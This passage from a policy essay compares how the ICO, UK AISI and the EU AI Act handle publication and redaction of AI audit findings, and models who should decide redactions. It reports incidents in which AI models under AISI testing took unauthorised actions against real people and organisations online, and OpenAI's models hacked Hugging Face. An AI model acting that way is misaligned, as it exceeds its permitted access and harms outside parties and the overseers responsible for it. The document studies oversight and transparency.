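In 2020 the ICO published a critical summary of its compulsory audit of the Department for Education and named the department. The Data Protection Act requires the ICO to tell an organisation the results of a consensual audit, but does not require it to tell the public. The ICO decides whether to publish and how much, within the limits of section 132.

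### What the AI Security Institute publishes about companies' models

UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is part of a government department, but it is not a regulator and cannot order a developer to do anything. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), written under its earlier name, UK AISI says it aims to release "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the tests.

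AISI's policy is to publish "a select portion", which allows it to withhold whole evaluations as well as passages within them. The policy does not commit AISI to listing its unpublished evaluations, so readers may not know that a test took place.

AISI withheld even the names of the models when it published its first results in May 2024. According to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024), AISI called the five models red, purple, green, blue and yellow, and did not reveal whether it had tested the latest versions. Readers could learn that leading models had certain weaknesses, but could not identify the weakest model in order to avoid it or ask its developer for an explanation.

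Six months later AISI and its American counterpart published a joint report that named the model they had tested, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They tested it before its release on 22 October but published the report on 19 November, so customers had used the model for four weeks before they could read the findings. On biology, the report included only the American results, as MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted. Biology is an obvious subject for national security restrictions, but the omission may have had another reason.

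UK AISI now often names the models it evaluates. Its list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*, includes evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In September 2026, the institute published an unfavourable evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the model's name in the title.

Developers see UK AISI's findings before the public does. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI published in October 2024, says that it needs time to report back to a developer before the model's release. Only named AISI staff who need the information can see it, and they use separate code names for the company and the test. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards, and that the government coordinates its work on AI risks with national security experts.

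It is less clear whether a developer may review or change AISI's text before publication. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* confirms that Anthropic has agreements with both institutes and describes the testing they did under them, but it doesn't mention any right to check drafts. Outsiders know more about OpenAI's veto over its private testers, because OpenAI has published excerpts from their contracts.

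AISI may sometimes have to keep a finding from the developer. In *Early lessons*, it wrote that it was still working out how to disclose findings to developers that might relate to national security. Suppose a test shows that a model can reproduce part of a classified method of attack. A full explanation would help the company fix the model, but it would also tell the company's staff that the method works. A private auditor would rarely have this problem, because it would not know the classified method.

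### An examiner's report on its own incident

In July 2026, AI models that AISI was testing took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI had set up the test, so it had to decide how much to reveal about its own conduct as well as the models'.

UK AISI published its *Incident Report* on 4 August, a week after discovering the problem. In it, AISI admits several errors. It had deliberately given the models internet access and had not reconsidered that risk quickly enough as models became more capable. It had no monitoring designed to follow the test in real time. In some runs, it had also misconfigured the instructions, so the task wrongly appeared to have no permitted solution.

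These admissions are embarrassing for a body that advises others on safe testing. AISI also defended itself, calling its settings common practice and itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices". The defence may be fair, but AISI could not judge it impartially.

AISI would have found it difficult to keep the incident entirely secret, because it had notified the software platform GitHub and contacted other affected parties, and the developers of the models were helping to investigate. The incident is therefore better evidence that AISI will report an error outsiders know about than that it would report one known only to its own staff.

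On 23 October AISI published a second, more technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which examined why Anthropic's model had acted as it did. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted records of the test, while a larger group could read redacted versions. The published excerpts mark redactions with words in square brackets. Most of these describe what is missing, such as a person's name or the code name of a test network, which tells readers more than a black bar would. The summary of the agreement covers access to the records, but not whether either organisation could ask for changes to the other's report.

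The second report concentrates on the model's faults and leaves AISI's security failures mainly to other publications. This division is reasonable, but someone who read only the second report would get a more flattering picture of AISI.

AISI also became more confident that the incident had caused no harm. In August it wrote that its investigation had "not identified any resulting real-world harm", and that some actions had a limited effect. In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) stated that "no real-world harm was caused". Further investigation may have justified the stronger wording, but the post's introduction gives no new evidence for it. Nobody redacted anything here, but someone who read only the later post would miss the uncertainty in the earlier one.

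Anthropic provided a partial check by publishing its own analysis on the same day. The two organisations had different interests, since blaming the model favours AISI and blaming the test design favours Anthropic. As one would expect, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) mentions near the start that AISI had enabled internet access and that the model's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. The two accounts agree that nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's model went wrong. But the organisations had discussed their findings while they worked, and both had reason to stay on good terms.

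AISI was also sharing the records with METR for an independent review. METR shares none of the blame, but it isn't a complete outsider, because it has worked with AISI since 2023 and its staff have close access to Anthropic. Its review would still give readers an outside opinion based on the authority's unredacted evidence, which few public authorities offer.

### The EU AI Act: a full report for the regulator and a summary for the public

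Under the EU's AI Act, developers report on their models, and the regulator can also examine the models directly. The Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can perform many kinds of task, and has stricter rules for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and Illinois. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, but the Act does not require them to publish the assessment.

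The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, though Meta declined. Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a developer sends a "Model Report" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the model, its risks and the developer's reasons for considering them acceptable. The developer may redact this copy only where national security law requires it.

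The public receives much less. A signatory publishes a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment at a high level. The signatory may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal "sensitive commercial information", and need not publish a summary if the model counts as similarly safe or safer compared with one already assessed.

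These terms are looser than California's, which protect trade secrets but not commercially sensitive information in general. The Code also does not require the developer to mark or explain what it removes. The advantage over California is that the AI Office has the full report and can compare it with the summary. If the Office found the summary misleading, it could press the developer to correct it, but the Code has no procedure for restoring a particular passage.

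The Code also requires the developer to include any available reports by outside evaluators in its Model Report, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The evaluators are to keep control over publishing their own findings, so the developer cannot use delivery of a report to the AI Office as a reason to take over its publication. This does not cancel a contract that already gives the developer a veto.

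Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the Act. It may do so to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether a developer complies if the documents it has obtained are not enough. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

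Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish the results, and Article 78 restricts what it may reveal. Article 78 requires everyone who helps apply the Act, including the outside experts, to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain in order to protect interests such as trade secrets, confidential business information, investigations and national security. An expert who found a serious fault could report it to the Commission but would have no general right to publish it, which is less freedom than the pymetrics auditors had.

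Article 78 allows some disclosure. Its protection for trade secrets has exceptions taken from EU trade secrets law, such as for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest, and authorities remain free to issue warnings. The Commission could therefore probably announce that a model had failed an evaluation without explaining how to exploit the failure, but it would decide whether to do so.

A journalist could ask for a Model Report under the EU's access law, as Fanta did for X's risk assessment, but the request would probably be harder to win. In Fanta's case, the Ombudsman argued mainly that X's report was meant for publication. Developers, however, write Model Reports for the regulator, and the Act itself provides for confidentiality.

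The table shows who chooses the public text in each case.

| Examination or report | Who chooses what the public sees | How the company can limit it | Is the company named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO's recruitment audits | ICO | Refuse consent, unless the ICO compels an audit | No |
| AISI's evaluations | AISI | Refuse access to an unreleased model | Often |
| Model Report under the EU Code | Developer | Summarise the report and remove text | Yes |
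| Commission evaluation under the AI Act | Commission | Claim confidentiality | Commission's choice |

### Legal access, political pressure and secrecy

None of these authorities depends on a fee from the company it examines. A developer cannot dismiss the ICO or the Commission after a bad report, whereas X could replace its auditor, FTI. Both authorities can also demand information by law, so they don't have to offer a lenient report in return for access.

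AISI has no such power, and in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. The model was Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic had never before left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The decision caused concern inside the government and AISI, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, who cites the Financial Times. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give AISI its new models.

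The first refusal became public about five weeks after AISI's incident report, which had embarrassed Anthropic. The timing does not show that Anthropic was retaliating, because AISI had just admitted weak security in its own tests, which would make any developer hesitate to hand over an unreleased model. AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluations only around the start of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

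The companies still gave AISI some access. By late October, Järviniemi and colleagues had tested both Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra with access to the models' full written reasoning. However, AISI had lost the chance to find a fault in Mythos 5.1 before customers did.

An examiner that can lose access in this way has a reason to write mildly. AISI does not seem to have done so with OpenAI, since its unfavourable evaluation of GPT-6 Astra came out three days after Kelly's report. It also tests models whose weights anyone can download, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, so their developers cannot withhold access. Readers might reasonably trust AISI's silence about a model a little more when the weights are open.

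The dependence is likely to continue. In October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

Political pressure is harder to observe. AISI belongs to a department whose ministers also want good relations with AI companies, and AISI has announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The Commission negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the largest developers are based. None of the cases above shows a politician removing a finding. But if a minister asked AISI to delay an awkward report, AISI could give "national security" or "sensitive" as its reason, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether that was the real reason.

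The ICO and the Commission have the strongest legal rights to obtain information, but secrecy duties restrict what they may do with it. AISI has the weakest rights, yet it has published more about individual models than the ICO did about individual recruitment tools. That was partly the ICO's choice, since it could have asked the companies for permission to name them.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers AISI's department, so anyone can request an unpublished evaluation. If the department refuses, the requester can complain to the ICO, which can order disclosure, subject to appeal and in some cases a ministerial veto. This gives the ICO more power over the department than the European Ombudsman had over the Commission in the X case. The exemptions for national security and commercial interests are wide, but both require weighing the public interest.

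However, a requester has to know what to ask for. AISI could help by listing every evaluation it completes and giving a one-line reason whenever it withholds the results. If even the existence of some tests is secret, AISI could publish the number of such tests each year. Developers might object that the list would reveal their release plans, but AISI could avoid this by adding each test only after the model's release.

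## Conflicts of interest against expertise: the arrangements compared

In nearly every arrangement for publishing sensitive reports, the company proposes the redactions. The arrangements differ in who decides, who has to explain the decision and who can reverse it.

| Arrangement | Who proposes | Who decides | Who explains, and to whom | Who holds the full text | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
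| EU Digital Services Act | Platform | Platform | Platform, to regulators | Platform and regulators | No stated power to restore text; the Commission may treat excessive redaction as an infringement |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Developer | Developer, to the public | Developer | Nobody; the Attorney General can seek fines from large developers |
| Illinois Act | Developer | Developer | Developer, to the public | Developer | Nobody expressly; the Attorney General can seek fines |
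| Anthropic's risk reports with METR's review | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, to the public; METR comments | Anthropic, and METR during the review | Nobody |
| OpenAI's published testing terms | OpenAI | OpenAI | No stated duty | OpenAI and the tester | Nobody |
| pymetrics contract | Company | Auditor | Auditor, to the public | Company and auditor | Nobody short of a court |
| European Medicines Agency (commercial redactions) | Company | Agency | Company, to the agency | Company and agency | The agency rules before publication |
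| SEC since 2019 | Company | Company | Company, to SEC staff if they ask | Company, and the SEC on request | SEC staff may ask the company to file the missing text |
| UK AISI's own evaluations | AISI | AISI | No stated duty | AISI | Information Commissioner, if someone requests the document and no exemption applies |

None of the rules written for AI companies' reports explicitly lets an outside authority restore a deleted passage. The European Commission might have released X's deleted passages under the EU's general law on access to documents, but it declined to.

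### What each party knows and what it gains

Deciding well whether to redact a passage requires judging how much disclosure would damage the company commercially, whether it would help someone do harm, how much the audit's findings depend on the passage, and how much the public needs to know what it says. No party is well placed to judge all four.

The audited company is the best judge of commercial harm. It usually also knows the most about technical danger, though it may not know which of its weaknesses a foreign intelligence service has already found. It can see how much a finding depends on a passage but has little reason to say so, and it is a poor judge of the public's interest in knowing about its failures. The company gains from publishing good news as well as from hiding bad findings, so it may leave in a sensitive detail that makes its safeguards look impressive and delete an equally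 sensitive one that doesn't.

Charnock and colleagues note that board minutes, incident reports and unredacted reports may become subject to compelled disclosure once a company has shared them. This risk can make a company resist even confidential sharing, so a developer that keeps the full text from a regulator may be more worried about later lawsuits than about the regulator. The Illinois General Assembly's exemption from freedom-of-information requests, which also covers the auditor's working papers, does not cover court demands.

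The auditor knows best which passages support its findings. It can judge technical danger if it employs the right specialists, but it seldom knows which details a competitor would value. An auditor with several developers as clients may know more, although it could hardly cite one client's secrets as a reason to refuse another's redaction. An auditor that agrees to withhold text protects its future work and access and avoids being sued. It also has reasons to publish, because doing so earns it a reputation for independence and striking passages attract more attention.

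Auditors may also become friendly with the company's staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between successive reviews, but new evaluators will probably misjudge more redactions while they learn the company's systems.

A regulator that receives several companies' full reports can compare them, which no single company can do. If three developers each claim the same method as a secret, none of them has much of an advantage to protect from the other two. The regulator also has the best claim to speak for the public, but it usually knows less than the company about both commercial harm and technical danger. Its own interest is mostly in caution, because officials are blamed if a passage they released helps an attacker, while few people will ever learn of a passage they withheld without good reason. Officials may also want to conceal that they missed a problem.

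Readers have the strongest interest in publication but cannot see the redacted passage. None of the arrangements in the table includes anyone to argue for it on their behalf.

### A model with four invented passages

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that disclosing a passage would do harm *H* and have public value *V*, each scored from 0 to 10. The company should withhold the passage if *H* is greater than *V*. Harm includes the company's losses when a competitor copies a secret, and anyone's losses when an attacker exploits a weakness. It does not include the loss of customers who leave after learning something true and unfavourable, because informing them is part of the purpose of an audit.

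A real decider brings in two other things. One is a private interest *B*, which is positive if the decider gains from hiding the passage and negative if it gains from publishing. The other is an error of judgment *E*, which is positive if the decider overrates the harm or underrates the public value, and negative if it does the reverse. The decider withholds the passage when:

*H* − *V* + *B* + *E* > 0

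The four passages come from an imaginary audit report on an AI developer:

- Training method: how the developer generates practice tasks for its models (harm 8, value 2).
- Unfixed security weakness: a way into the servers that hold the model's weights (harm 9, value 5).
- Failed safety test: the model helped with most of the dangerous requests it should have refused (harm 2, value 8).
- Understaffed monitoring team: two people review the alerts about the company's AI agents, and nobody does so at night (harm 3, value 6).

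The developer should withhold the training method and the security weakness, and readers should see the failed test and the staffing problem. Each cell in the table adds the net harm, the decider's private interest and the decider's error, in that order.

| Passage | Net harm (*H* − *V*) | Company decides | Auditor decides | Regulator decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | 6 | 6 + 1 + 0 = 7, withholds | 6 − 1 − 6 = −1, **wrongly reveals** | 6 + 1 − 3 = 4, withholds |
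| Unfixed security weakness | 4 | 4 + 3 + 0 = 7, withholds | 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, withholds | 4 + 1 − 1 = 4, withholds |
| Failed safety test | −6 | −6 + 7 + 0 = 1, **wrongly hides** | −6 − 1 + 0 = −7, publishes | −6 + 1 + 1 = −4, publishes |
| Understaffed monitoring team | −3 | −3 + 5 + 0 = 2, **wrongly hides** | −3 − 1 + 0 = −4, publishes | −3 + 1 + 3 = 1, **wrongly hides** |

The company makes no errors of judgment here, yet it redacts both passages that readers should see. The auditor publishes both, but it also publishes the training method because it badly underestimates the method's value to a competitor. The regulator redacts the passage on thin staffing because it accepts the company's argument that disclosure would invite attacks.

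These results depend on the numbers chosen. If the auditor's error about the training method were −4 instead of −6, it would decide all four passages correctly. If the error stays at −6 but the auditor fears losing its client or being sued, so that its private interest is +5 for every passage, it hides the staffing problem, at −3 + 5 + 0 = 2, though it still publishes the failed test. It also withholds the training method, at 6 + 5 − 6 = 5, which is the correct decision, but it does so to protect itself. An auditor under pressure can therefore seem more careful with secrets than an independent one.

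The model can't show who would decide best in reality, but it helps distinguish expertise, which reduces errors, from independence, which reduces private interest. Better specialists would help the regulator, which would publish the staffing problem if its error fell from 3 to 1. They would not make this company publish the failed test, because it already understands the test perfectly.

### Paying auditors differently: the Gujarat experiment

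In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether auditors report more honestly when they no longer depend on the companies they audit. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting factories must have an environmental audit every year. Each factory normally hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons and reported to the factory and the regulator.

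The system already had safeguards on paper. An audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

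The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. They had engineering colleges repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, which the study calls backchecks.
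4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were closer to the backchecks.

Late in the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at some of the other factories, where auditors did not expect them. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of these factories met the limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent of the backcheck readings exceeded it. Many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low ones. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limits.

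The new system made such false reports about 80 per cent less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories in the new one, so better auditors were probably not the reason. Those factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a measure of how much readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator penalised most harshly.

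An auditor who judges a redaction is in a similar position to one who records a pollution reading, because the client wants a particular answer and outsiders can't easily check it. The same pollution auditing firms, with the same skills, gave different answers when their incentives changed, so the problem was largely private interest rather than incompetence. An AI auditor who wanted to please a developer might likewise approve borderline redactions and occasionally object to a trivial one.

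The experiment also gives reason to doubt the independence rules in the Digital Services Act. Gujarat limited auditors to three years with one client, compared with ten under the Act, and false reporting was still common. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A levy on developers could fund a central pool like the one in Gujarat.

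However, a second pollution measurement shows roughly what the first should have been, whereas two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a redacted passage is material. A backcheck could still have another reviewer judge a sample of redactions without seeing the auditor's answers. Frequent disagreement would at least show which auditors needed a closer look. Paying auditors for agreement would be riskier, because they might learn to give whatever answer they expected from the second reviewer.

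The researchers could not measure the separate effect of each change. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforced each other. Without backchecks, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee without reporting more accurately. A law that copied only the central pool might therefore achieve little.

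Random assignment would also be harder in AI. The experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, but far fewer organisations could examine a frontier developer, and some of those would have ties to the developer or its competitors. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's affairs. They also warn that the effects might fade after the two years they studied, for instance if the checkers began to collude with the auditors.

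### The company proposes and the auditor certifies

The company, the auditor and the regulator tend to misjudge different passages, so sharing the decision could prevent mistakes that any one of them would make alone. In the simplest shared arrangement, the company marks what it wants to withhold, and the auditor publicly states whether each redaction is justified and material. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which the developer has a narrow right to redact, while the evaluator controls the rest of the report and discloses any redaction that is material to its conclusions.

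METR has published a certificate of this kind under weaker terms. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the company Hugging Face. It opens with a "redaction summary statement", according to which OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. METR and OpenAI tried to agree on how to describe each redaction. The statement was also the place to disclose any important redaction whose description they could not agree on.

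The certificate covers only deleted information. The investigators also made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to other feedback from OpenAI. These edits may well have improved the report, but readers cannot tell from a certificate about redactions how far a company influenced the wording.

If the certificate is only a comment, the company in the model can still hide the failed test, though readers learn that something material is missing. If the company may redact only what the auditor certifies, the auditor can stop it from hiding both the failed test and the staffing problem. The training method is at risk of disclosure, because the auditor doesn't understand its commercial value, but this gives the company an incentive to explain that value. If its explanation reduces the auditor's error from −6 to −3, the total becomes 6 − 1 − 3 =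 2, and the auditor certifies the redaction.

The most serious weakness is that the company chooses and pays the certifier. X replaced a critical auditor after one round, and Gujarat's auditors often gave their clients false passes. Terzis and colleagues warn that traditional audit firms may reduce ambitious audits to standard procedures, and a statement that "the redactions appear reasonable" could easily become boilerplate. A certificate bought this way could be worse than none, because readers might trust redactions they would otherwise have questioned.

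Lawmakers could remove much of this weakness by having a public body assign the auditors, pay them and recheck some of their certificates. That body would need a pool of qualified auditors, which governments have only begun to consider. Virginia recently enacted a law directing officials to study whether a system of independent verification organisations is feasible, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

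### The auditor decides and the company may appeal

A stronger version gives the decision to the auditor and lets the company appeal to a regulator. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for disputes over audit findings. The people audited would have a fixed period to request corrections to a draft. If they or their managers disputed the findings, a review board would rule on the appeal, using notes or a recording of the audit. Any restrictions that followed from the audit would normally stay in force until the ruling. The same caution would keep a disputed passage redacted during an appeal, because publication cannot be undone.

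An appeal would protect the training method in the model. The auditor would decide to publish it, the company would appeal, and the regulator would withhold it. Auditors might also become less timid, since a regulator would share the responsibility if a passage turned out to be a real secret. They would still need legal protection for decisions that nobody appealed.

But the company would also appeal against publishing the staffing problem, and the regulator would wrongly agree. If an auditor wrongly redacts a passage, no reader knows enough to appeal. Appeals would therefore correct the auditor only when it had disclosed too much, and the regulator's own mistakes could add to the secrecy. To balance this, the regulator would also have to review some redactions that the auditor and the company had agreed on.

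A developer might appeal against every unfavourable passage to delay publication. This is a strong objection if each appeal holds up the whole report, but a weaker one if only the disputed passages wait for a ruling, as under the SEC's old procedure. The regulator could be required to rule within 30 days, and a company that lost could pay the costs of the appeal. The company would also risk the embarrassment of a public ruling that it had tried to hide something without good reason.

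### The regulator checks a sample

The regulator could instead follow the SEC, which lets companies redact first and then reads the full text of some redacted passages, but also penalise improper redactions. Suppose it checks 20 per cent of redactions, as in Gujarat, and imposes a penalty worth 15 on the model's scale. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 15 = 3, which reduces the company's total for redacting the failed test from 1 to −2, so the company publishes it. The staffing problem stays hidden, because sampling deters only abuses that the regulator can recognise, and the regulator mistakenly considers that redaction proper.

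Random checks are also better at catching many small abuses than one large one. If each redaction has a 20 per cent chance of being checked, a company with ten improper redactions escapes detection about 11 per cent of the time (0.8<sup>10</sup>), while a company with one escapes 80 per cent of the time, even if that redaction hides its worst finding. This is a serious objection to using random checks on AI audit reports, where a single test result may matter more than ten redacted names.

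The regulator could check every redaction that the auditor calls material and a random sample of the others. It might even be able to check them all. If five developers each published four reports a year, each with five redactions, the regulator would have 100 passages to read, far fewer than the European Medicines Agency handled in its first year. Heavily redacted reports, like METR's November assessment of Anthropic, would raise that number considerably.

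The regulator's checks on material redactions would work well with certification by an assigned auditor. The auditor would know which passages supported its findings, and the checks would discourage it from approving redactions too easily. This combination seems the most promising of the designs considered here, because it uses the auditor's knowledge without relying on its goodwill. The regulator would still need specialists who could recognise that a redaction like that of the staffing problem was improper.

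Any such check requires the full text, which Illinois officials have no explicit right to see. From January 2029, the state's emergency management agency must publish yearly reports that include any changes it recommends to the Act. The agency could use the first report to ask for that right.

### Separate deciders for trade secrets and security

Judging a trade secret takes different expertise from judging a security danger, so a law could assign the two decisions to different bodies. The company would then have a reason to label a passage in whichever way sent it to the more lenient body. For example, it could describe a staffing problem as a cybersecurity matter to send it to security officials, who would be blamed for an attack but not for excessive secrecy. The auditor should therefore assign the label, since it has read the passage and doesn't benefit in the same way from hiding it.

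Specialist bodies that each weigh only one kind of harm can wrongly vote to publish a passage that causes both. Suppose a passage would do commercial harm of 3 and security harm of 3, and has a public value of 5. The company should withhold it, because the total harm is 6. But the trade-secret body and the security body would each compare a harm of 3 with a value of 5 and vote to publish. One decider has to add up the harms, so the specialists should give estimates and leave the decision to the auditor or the regulator.

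Varying how long redactions last makes more sense than varying who decides them. A security weakness stops being dangerous once the company has fixed it. If the repair reduces the harm from 9 to 1, the net harm in the model falls from 4 to −4, and readers should see the passage. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could recommend a period for repairs and later check whether the developer had fixed the problem. The redaction could expire when that period ends. A training method may stay valuable for much longer, so a trade-secret redaction could have a review date instead.

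The redaction should have a fixed expiry date. If it expired only when the weakness was repaired, a company could keep an embarrassing finding hidden by leaving the weakness open. A fixed date gives the company a reason to repair it quickly. If the weakness were still open on that date and publication would endanger other people, the regulator could extend the redaction and announce the extension.

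Some findings are too serious to wait for redaction. Charnock and colleagues propose that in exceptional cases, when a developer's own safeguards have failed, the evaluator could send a largely unredacted report to a government body. Someone with the power to act would then know about the danger while the public version stayed redacted. They acknowledge that developers may be less willing to accept such a rule while assessments are voluntary.
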